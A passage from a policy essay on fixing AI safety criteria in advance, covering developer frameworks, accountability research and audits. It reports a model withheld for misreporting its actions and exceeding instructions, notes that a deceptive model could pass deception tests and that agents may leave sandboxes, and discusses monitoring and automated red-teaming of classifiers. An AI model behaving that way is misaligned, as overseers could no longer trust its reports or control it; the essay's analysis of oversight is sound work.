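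About half of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure. If investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported many of these trials as successes. This is the most direct evidence that criteria drift when they are set late. Registration may not have caused the whole fall from 57% to 8%, though. Ordinary heart care improved over those decades, which left less room for new treatments to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first.

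Registration also fails if nobody compares the result with the plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered or published plans. In 58 of them, the investigators had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

The comparison with AI developers is imperfect. A journal that promises to publish any result removes most of the author's stake in the outcome, but nobody can promise a company that it may release a model whatever the tests show. The psychology figures may therefore exaggerate what an early criterion would achieve for AI, and the heart trials are a closer match. But an AI company also stands to lose far more from a failed test than a psychologist does from a failed hypothesis, so the temptation to revise the criterion is probably stronger. A developer can also keep changing its model until it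 passes, which is desirable unless the test is a poor proxy for safety.

### Anthropic's graded goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is an unusually detailed record of a developer setting goals in advance and judging itself on them. The company says it wants the goals to be a "forcing function" that gets many departments to work together. The table shows the status of its main goals on 19 October 2026, according to Anthropic's own log.

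| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red team better than the public bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Declared complete, more than two months early |
| First phase of ambitious security projects | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Alignment measures, called "Upholding Claude's Constitution" | None given in the log | Retired, with one part less extensive than planned |
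| Roadmap for policymakers | None given in the log | Declared fulfilled on 8 July |
| Improvements across company security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records and AI monitoring of internal development | 1 January 2027 | Open |

The red-teaming goal has the clearest result. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, and compared it with people who had attacked them for bounties between April and September. Across the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

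Anthropic judged these findings "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties, "which is the test we set". That was the company's own judgement, and with only eight questions, the 24 combinations were not independent trials. But Anthropic had stated the comparison beforehand, so readers can see what counted as success, and a score of 23 out of 24 leaves little room for dispute. The result is evidence that Anthropic can attack its safeguards well, but a separate objective is needed for whether the safeguards can withstand such attacks.

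The security projects had no comparable test. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months because it wanted the same staff to work on broader security improvements. It published its assessment 19 days after the new deadline. For one project, it had built prototypes of a highly secure working environment but had not focused on matching physical security, and it concluded that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". For the other, whose goal it renamed in the same entry, it claimed to have "broadly achieved" the goal "in full", so readers can't tell whether it met the goal completely or only broadly. If the company had listed the components beforehand, it could have reported how many it had finished.

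The alignment goal concerned Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. The company had kept the document public and tested its models against it. It had also attacked its own arguments that its models were safe, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It had checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution, but stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic has since retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals work best. For now, the only promise with a deadline in the roadmap's alignment section is to publish updates to the Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them.

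Dropping a check that has found no problems can be sensible, but the check may have found none because it was weak. In its roadmap, Anthropic promised to try to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". It did not explain why it attacked its own safety arguments less extensively than planned, so outsiders can't judge whether it kept that promise.

Anthropic removes parts of the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers, but shows the full version to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Secrecy is reasonable for security goals, but where a removed passage contains the criterion, the public has to rely on the company's own judgment of whether it met the goal.

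Seven goals are too few to prove that vague criteria drift, but the results are consistent with it. Others can dispute the verdict on the goal that stated a comparison, while the verdicts on the rest relied on words such as "broadly". Anthropic still deserves credit for dating its changes in the log, since critics could not make most of these points otherwise.

### Rules that changed as models approached them

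Missing a roadmap goal has no set consequence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, however, tied thresholds to safeguards the company had to have in place, so changes to that policy are a harder test of whether a criterion set in advance lasts.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to the security standard it must meet for models that cross certain thresholds. The standard already did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable government. The amendment extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic described the revision as minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the company had quietly weakened its own requirement at the last minute so that it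 could meet it.

The narrower standard may have been the right one, because protecting model weights from an expert who already works at the company is very hard, and a standard nobody can meet is of little use. But Anthropic could have reached that conclusion a year earlier. Because it made the change just before the standard took effect, outsiders cannot tell whether it had learned something new about the threat from insiders or about its own progress toward meeting the original standard.

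Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause. Under the first version, from 2023, it would stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone.

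Chris Painter of METR told the same magazine that he understood the reasons but feared that, without fixed thresholds that force a decision, danger could rise gradually without any single moment causing alarm.

Anthropic's argument is serious, but the company could have made it in 2023, when it also had rivals. The difference was that the pledge might soon constrain the company. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The timing doesn't prove a motive, and Anthropic had also hoped that others would copy its policy, but they mostly didn't make matching promises to pause.

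Anthropic dropped the pledge, but the April 2026 version leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks fit. In November it postponed the start of training for its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the security and safety standards it requires before such training, and that no incident prompted the decision. Chief executive Dario Amodei presents this and related steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Other companies can see this delay but can't rely on Anthropic to delay training again.

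#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, released in December 2023, covered four areas of risk, including persuasion and model autonomy, and scored models on four levels. According to ZDNET's *OpenAI unveils new safety plan for frontier AI models*, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards applied, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower.

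In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the four levels in its *Preparedness Framework* to two. The old rule stopped development if a model still scored "critical" with its safeguards in place. Under the new rule, development can continue if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether they do, and the company's leaders can reject its recommendation, with oversight by a board committee.

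In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle it through rules on model behaviour and limits on political campaigning. The company said it would track only risks that meet five conditions, including that the risk is measurable and the harm is instantaneous or irremediable.

The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Setting these conditions in advance is better than an unplanned retreat because readers know what could lead OpenAI to lower its requirements. But rivals know this too, so a company considering a careless release can expect OpenAI to relax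 its rules in response.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was revising the framework again in August 2026 while strengthening safeguards for its most capable models. The company was also deciding whether its forthcoming model Astra had crossed the "Critical" cyber threshold. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted an easier test, since it had tightened its practice in the meantime, but it was rewriting the framework while an important decision under it was pending.

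Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels and an approach to deceptive models, and warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar measures. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's own governance councils approve the response, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies.

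All three companies had thus made some of their commitments depend on what rivals do. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the earliest policies set conditions for halting development but already allowed developers to update them as they learned more. Developers need that freedom to correct mistakes, but they can also use it to remove a condition they are about to fail.

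### OpenAI's conditions for training

OpenAI has since moved some decisions to an earlier stage. In August 2026, it made "more evidence of alignment" a condition for starting its largest planned training run, but did not set a threshold for meeting it.

Some of the controls it introduced that month were much more exact. Under the monitoring rules described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to several teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could check this from two timestamps. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers.

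On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that developers can't fully predict.

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The team responsible for a run writes the case. Another employee then writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to start a prepared plan to pause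 every affected run.

The dissent addresses the bias that Nancy Leveson described in people whose job is to argue that a system is safe. The vetoes make it harder for one enthusiastic manager to decide that the evidence is enough. However, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI was also still putting them into practice.

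Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the list would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, but he doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to treat an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This is a good suggestion for anyone defining a criterion early, because a company that counts only successful violations will record fewer incidents when its containment improves, even if its models behave just as badly.

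OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment as access to the model widens. This fixes when the company must decide whether a model advances, but not what evidence the decision should rest on, because reviewers judge whether the protections together are "sufficient".

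OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back. The company's head of safety systems told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to exceed its instructions without asking. Anyone can state "no worse than the previous model" as a criterion before training begins, even without knowing what an ideal score would be, but it allows whatever faults the previous model had.

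Undefined promises are easier to reinterpret. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the pledge. OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord.

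#### Thresholds without values

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all frontier developers share a set of thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal followed a 22 November essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring needed at each step.

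OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has *N* tokens and the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions. It works well as a shared standard in some ways, because it needs no human judges and changes smoothly as models improve.

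But the result depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each assign a passage a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰. One divides it into 20 tokens, so its perplexity is 2³, or 8. The other divides it into 30 tokens, so its perplexity is 2², or 4. They predict the passage equally well, but the second appears far more capable. The developers would therefore have to agree on a common unit, such as the letter or byte. They would also need a text that no model had seen in training.

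OpenAI's post contains no threshold values. For the first threshold, it proposes demonstrating safeguards related to monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, but it doesn't specify how monitorable a model must be. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

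On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for a law that would let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He too gave no values for the thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified government agency.

Leaving the numbers open is understandable when the companies have only just begun to discuss them. But the longer they wait, the more the argument for setting criteria early applies to the thresholds too. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, which helps others check its claims but also lets everyone negotiating a threshold see which side of it OpenAI's current models would fall on. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on thresholds for models that nobody has trained yet.

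### Whether a good enough criterion can exist early

The evidence so far supports the claims about knowledge, stakes and drift, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a good criterion before the relevant facts are known. Amodei concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI's radical effects were not yet present in earlier years and that nobody knew exactly what form they would take. He writes that this made the right policies difficult to design, even if there had been the will to act. Anthropic and others therefore concentrated on measures that keep options open, such as transparency laws.

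In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky argued for making commitments before the science is mature, because dangerous models might otherwise arrive before the rules. He accepted that the first commitments would be rough and expected people to improve them through use. Someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away loses little by agreeing to an if-then commitment, because it isn't triggered until such a model arrives. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, where his wife is president, so he isn't a neutral judge of how such policies have turned out.

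*OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2023 policy, welcomes such documents for a similar reason. It argues that making safety measures conditional on test results "in a prespecified way" is good, and so is committing to them publicly, even when the thresholds are too high.

Early criteria have had mixed results. OpenAI's 2023 categories for cybersecurity and biological weapons are still in use. Its "Critical" cyber threshold, written well before Astra existed, worked as an early criterion should when it led to burdensome restrictions on OpenAI's own research in August 2026. The persuasion category was less successful. OpenAI removed it in 2025 but by 2026 again had a category for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's early requirement to test every three months and its sixfold safety margin proved hard to apply.

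People who want binding commitments can accept that early rules are rough and still object to letting the developer revise them. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the problem in 1977. A government may promise a policy to get people to act on the promise, then find it convenient to do something else once they have. People who foresee this won't act on the promise. Anthropic's pledge to pause could have reassured its rivals that they could slow down without being overtaken, but only if they believed Anthropic would keep the pledge when doing so went against its interests.

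A binding rule has the opposite fault of preserving mistakes. It also does little good if it binds only one company, as Anthropic complained of its own pledge. Amodei now wants compliance to be compulsory, as in aviation and medicine, arguing that one careless company could endanger the public. OpenAI's position has been less settled. When it proposed international standards for frontier AI in September, it said they would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

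The two sides disagree less if whoever sets the objective separates a minimum from a target. The earlier calculation from a tolerated risk gave a permitted bypass rate of anywhere from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200,000, depending on guesses about attackers. The setter could make 1 in 20 a binding minimum at once, because a safeguard that fails it is inadequate even on the most optimistic guesses. A target of 1 in 2,000 could stay provisional while researchers improve the guesses, since the current evidence is too weak to justify fixing it permanently.

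People can set a good enough criterion early when they can identify results that would be unacceptable on any reasonable assumption. This seems possible for biological misuse and cyberattacks. It is less clear for deceptive models, because a developer can't yet say which evidence would rule out deception, and a model may score low on a deception test because it is deceptive. In that case, whoever sets the objective can still fix the procedure early, such as who will write the dissent and what happens to the model while reviewers disagree.

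### A fair rule for revisions

Some early criteria will be wrong, so whoever sets the criteria should at the same time write a rule for changing them. Each part of that rule should prevent a particular kind of drift.

The developer should keep a dated log of changes that preserves the old wording. Without the dates, readers would not know that Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it. Readers can also use the log to check whether a change only corrects an honest mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic corrected the deadline for its security projects from 15 to 30 September, and readers could confirm from the May entry that it had originally set 30 September.

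Each entry should give reasons, including what the people making the change knew about coming results. Others can assess a reason such as "We needed the staff for more urgent security work", but "We clarified the language" is not enough when the clarification changes a verdict. A change is a loosening if any model or action could fail under the old wording and pass under the new, whatever the developer calls it. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its 90 days for publishing a new Constitution run from the deployment of a model trained on it, rather than from the internal update. That may be a more sensible starting point, but the company could now publish later than before and still be on time.

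A notice period gives outsiders time to object before a looser rule takes effect. With 60 days' notice, the old security standard would still have applied to Claude Opus 4 at its release. Tightening a rule needs no notice, because a stricter rule can't help a developer pass a test it was about to fail. Anthropic could therefore raise its requirements for training in November 2026 without waiting.

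The developer should also be unable to loosen a criterion while a test under it is pending. This rule works better if it applies to each model separately, because a large developer always has some model in testing and could otherwise never loosen a criterion. A model has to meet the criteria that were in force when its training began, and any stricter ones adopted since. If the developer loosens a criterion in March, a model it began training in January still has to meet the old version, while one begun after the notice period can use the new one. If the developer replaces one test with another and nobody can say which is stricter, models already in training should pass both.

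A drawback is that a developer may discover that its test is faulty and that safe models fail it. It would then have to leave a good model unused or ask for an exception. An exception is better than a hurried revision, provided that someone without a stake in the release grants it, it covers a single model, and it is logged as an exception rather than a pass. Anthropic did something similar in October 2024, although it granted the leniency itself. It reported its missed deadline and other shortfalls as failures to meet its policy before explaining how it had changed the rules.

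A rule that makes a company wait 60 days before relaxing its own safety requirements is hardest to keep under competition. If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, the company may lose customers while it waits. OpenAI's clause about rivals commits it to publicly acknowledging such a change and giving reasons, but not to waiting first. A company may be unwilling to accept a waiting period that its rivals don't have, for the same reason that Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. It would lose much less by waiting if its rivals had to follow the same revision rule.

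## Accountability: who sets the standard, who audits, who answers

A company is more likely to keep to its objective, and to any rule about revising it, when somebody can hold it accountable for a breach. In a widely used 2007 definition, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a board. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the party may then face consequences. The forum therefore needs a standard to judge the conduct against.

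Fixing a safety objective in advance helps with setting the standard, auditing against it, and holding the developer to account. Suppose a developer's safeguards let through 1 in 500 serious attempts to misuse its model. If nobody named an overseer, the developer can commission a report from whichever reviewer it expects to be most lenient. If nobody set a standard, the developer can call 1 in 500 good, a critic can call it reckless, and no one can settle the argument. If nobody agreed on consequences, the overseer has to invent a penalty while customers already depend on the model. These problems are much easier to handle if the parties agreed at the start that a named auditor would test the safeguards against a limit of 1 in 2,000, and that the company would restrict the model until they passed.

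### Answering for results and answering for method

People are judged only on results under outcome accountability, and only on how they worked under process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a handbook chapter, points out that most real systems mix the two. An AI developer answers for an outcome if it pays a fine when its model helps a novice build a weapon, and for process if a reviewer examines how it chose and tested its safeguards.

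For a long time most psychologists favoured holding people accountable for their process rather than their outcomes. In a 1996 paper, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates had people judge other people's attitudes. Some participants expected to explain how they reached their judgements, some expected to answer for accuracy, and others expected neither. Expecting to explain their method improved people's judgements, while expecting to answer for accuracy did not and could make them more erratic. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without telling the batter what to do.

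Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues later ran a much longer experiment in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, volunteers estimated the probabilities of political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The experiment had 1,850 participants and 137 questions. The researchers gave the main groups the same 90 minutes of training and randomly assigned people to be held accountable for accuracy, for process, or for both equally.

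The process score was more careful than most companies could manage. Half of it came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from trained forecasters who rated the participants' written reasons. For accuracy, the researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores

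(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. On a yes-or-no question, giving the right answer a 63% chance scores 0.28, and giving it a 59% chance scores 0.33. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, but its members had joined by a different route and had no training, so that comparison is weaker.

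Among individuals, the gap between outcome and process accountability was much smaller, about 0.02, and appeared mainly on questions asked later in the season, which suggests that people held accountable for results learned from them.

The process group's explanations were more persuasive. Readers changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% of the outcome group's. These changes usually improved the forecasts, but those prompted by the process group's explanations improved them no more than those prompted by the outcome group's. This should concern overseers who read safety cases, because people who answer for the quality of their reasoning may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

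*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) pooled nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. On complex tasks, people held accountable for outcomes performed better by 0.48 standard deviations, which puts the average person in that group ahead of about 68% of the process group. On simple tasks, the process group performed better by 0.96 standard deviations. This partly matches *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), in which process accountability improved judgement on simple tasks but gave no such advantage on complex ones.

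This is thin evidence for an AI regulator. Even after Sharon and colleagues split the experiments by complexity, the results within each group varied far more than chance would explain. The sample sizes in their table add up to 1,362, but they report 1,080 participants in total. Other work, such as *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, has found no effect. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't help on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made people do worse.

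Unlike the volunteer forecasters, who had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, a company may profit from a dangerous release. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau in which people made simulated investments on behalf of others. Those who had to answer for the outcome took more risks that were likely to benefit themselves at the other party's expense than those who had to explain their process. This result conflicts with the tournament's, and the experiment is closer to the position of a company whose customers and neighbours bear much of the risk.

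Managers inside one firm may also answer to different people. *Do the Right Thing*, which simulated a meeting at an advertising agency, suggests that managers who have to justify themselves may defend their department's preferred way of making decisions. A safety team and a sales team could likewise become more stubborn when a board asks them to justify their views of a release.

The biggest difference is that forecasters accountable for outcomes saw about three questions resolved each month, while a developer accountable only for catastrophes may get no feedback for decades. Outcome accountability therefore suits results that occur often enough to be counted, such as successful attacks in a red-team exercise or agents leaving their sandbox. For catastrophes, an overseer has to judge the developer's method. The group accountable for both method and outcomes did nearly as well as the group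 accountable for outcomes alone, which is mildly encouraging for a regime that has to use both.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 set goal-based rules that made it hard to say who should be held accountable. It replaced detailed local by-laws with a national code that specified the results buildings had to achieve. For example, the outside of a house had to resist moisture adequately. Builders could follow an officially approved design or propose an alternative. A local council or a private certifier then had to be satisfied "on reasonable grounds" that the building would comply.

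In the 1990s builders put up many houses in a Mediterranean style, with smooth plastered walls and little or no roof overhang. Rain got behind the plaster and couldn't get out. Many of the later houses also had frames of untreated timber, which rotted. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes had been affected and that the total cost would be around NZ$11 billion.

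In "Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes" (2003), the political scientist Peter May attributed much of the failure to gaps in accountability. Under a prescriptive code, a builder is responsible for following the instructions. Once New Zealand removed many of the instructions, the system didn't make clear who was responsible for keeping walls dry. The designer could blame the builder, who could blame the maker of the cladding, who could blame the plasterer. The council could say that the design had seemed reasonable on paper. Private certifiers were paid by the people whose buildings they approved.

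"Adequate resistance to moisture" is a good goal, and a homeowner can tell when a wall has failed. But an inspector who looks at a new wall in dry weather can't tell whether it will leak in five years. Inspectors needed a test that predicted this, such as spraying a sample wall with water under air pressure and checking how much got through. Until the code's official guidance included a test of this kind, inspectors decided for themselves what counted as "reasonable grounds."

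Courts eventually provided some of the missing accountability by holding councils liable for careless approvals and inspections, but they found that the national building authority owed the owners no duty of care. Many of the companies that had built the houses no longer existed. Because an owner could recover the whole loss from any party at fault, councils often paid those companies' shares with local taxpayers' money.

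The goal-based code was only one of the causes. The government's approved designs had come to allow untreated timber, so some builders used a bad material while following specific official guidance. Houses would also have rotted under a prescriptive code with the same mistake, but it would have been easier to say whose mistake it was.

After a disaster, a frontier AI company can dissolve or run out of money, and several parties could be blamed. If a law requires only "adequate safeguards", the developer can point to the evaluator who found no problem. The evaluator can reply that it had only four days to test the model, and the cloud company that ran the model can say it never saw the tests. Whoever writes the objective can prevent much of this blame-shifting by assigning each test to one party and stating what that party must show.

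### What an auditor needs before starting

Accountants have had to work out when an audit is worth doing. For audits of things other than historical financial accounts, many follow ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It covers subjects as varied as carbon emissions and computer security. An auditor compares the subject with criteria, which are the benchmarks for judging it. Before accepting the work, the auditor has to decide whether the criteria are suitable, and they need five characteristics:

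- **Relevance:** they produce information that helps the intended readers make decisions.
- **Completeness:** they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- **Reliability:** different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results.
- **Neutrality:** they don't bias the result.
- **Understandability:** the intended readers can understand the result.

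Readers must also be able to find out what the criteria were. The criterion "the company's safeguards are good" is not reliable, because two auditors would mean different things by "good". A criterion that the company wrote after reading its own test results is likely not neutral.

One safeguard might have staff review alerts about possible weapons work. A suitable criterion might be that, from January to March, staff reviewed at least 99% of serious alerts within 30 minutes, with "serious" defined by the type of request. An auditor could pick 300 of the serious alerts at random and compare the timestamps. If staff reviewed all 300 in time, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that they were late for no more than about 1% of all serious alerts in that period.

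A company's staff could review every alert on time and still miss most attackers if the company defined "serious" so narrowly that the worst requests never raised an alert. Auditors therefore often check both whether the company designed a control well enough to achieve its purpose and whether the control worked as designed throughout the audit period.

An auditor who sticks to criteria fixed early may ignore an obvious danger that the criteria omit. Reporting such dangers separately from the verdict reduces this problem. The auditor can then raise a danger without pretending that the company broke a rule it was never given, and the company can't use the criteria to silence the auditor.

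### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all three.

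Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no technical standards for what auditors must test, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, although the companies promise to meet regularly to develop standards.

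Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord doesn't specify whose intention counts, so in practice it will be the company's. Suppose one company intends its safeguards to stop 99.95% of serious attempts and they stop 99.9%, while another intends to stop 90% and stops 92%. Only the second company's controls are operating as intended, even though they let through 80 times the share of serious attempts.

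The phrase also leads the auditor to check whether a control works rather than whether the company designed it well enough. An auditor could interpret the task more broadly and ask what a reasonable company would intend, but a company that disliked the answer could correctly reply that it had agreed to something narrower.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She also worries that an auditor could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells audits of this kind, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but her reading of the accord is right.

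#### The order of the deadlines

The White House and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies are to have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Had an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord, which they "will aim to" do |

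The auditor is therefore hired a month before the standards are set. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor would want to see the criteria before agreeing to the work. A company that hires first may also choose an auditor partly because that auditor is relaxed about what the standards should contain.

Hiring the auditor early can help if it reads the draft standards and points out wording that nobody could check. But an auditor that writes the standards or designs the controls would later be judging its own work, which Desai cites as a reason to doubt an auditor's objectivity. A company could avoid this problem by paying one firm to comment on the drafts and another to do the audit.

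The board committee has a similar difficulty, since its target date for reviewing compliance is the day the minimum standards are due. If a company takes until the deadline, the committee will have no conduct under the standards to review. It could check that the company had hired people and written documents, but an auditor could not fairly test any period before February against the new standards.

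The companies wouldn't have to invent every criterion. Desai mentions a joint scheme from the American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC that combines an established examination of a company's controls with a certificate for AI agents, and requires new technical tests every quarter. Schemes like this are probably more useful to a business buying an AI agent than to an overseer worried about a new weapon, but they show that auditors and engineers can agree on written criteria for part of the problem.

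Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditors' findings. Board members have a legal duty to the company and may well take a bad report seriously, but the people who would suffer most from a failure have no way to question the directors.

### Who sets the standard

Lawmakers and companies have tried or proposed several other ways of dividing the work. The table shows the position in December 2026.

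| Arrangement | Who writes the criterion | Who can demand an answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | The state attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | The state attorney general and a new state office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly the developer | The state, with safety audits | Enacted |
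| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The law sets a general duty, and the developer proposes what risk is acceptable | The European Commission | The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |
| White House accord | The company | A committee of its own board | Signed, with deadlines from 31 December |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The member companies | The authority | Planned |
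| Licensed private verifiers | The government sets results and the verifiers devise tests | The verifier, and the government above it | A proposal, parts of which have reached legislation |

#### Developers bound to their own frameworks

SB 53 applies its main duties to developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, their capability thresholds and how they reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A fine of that size is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of these developers, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry them more.

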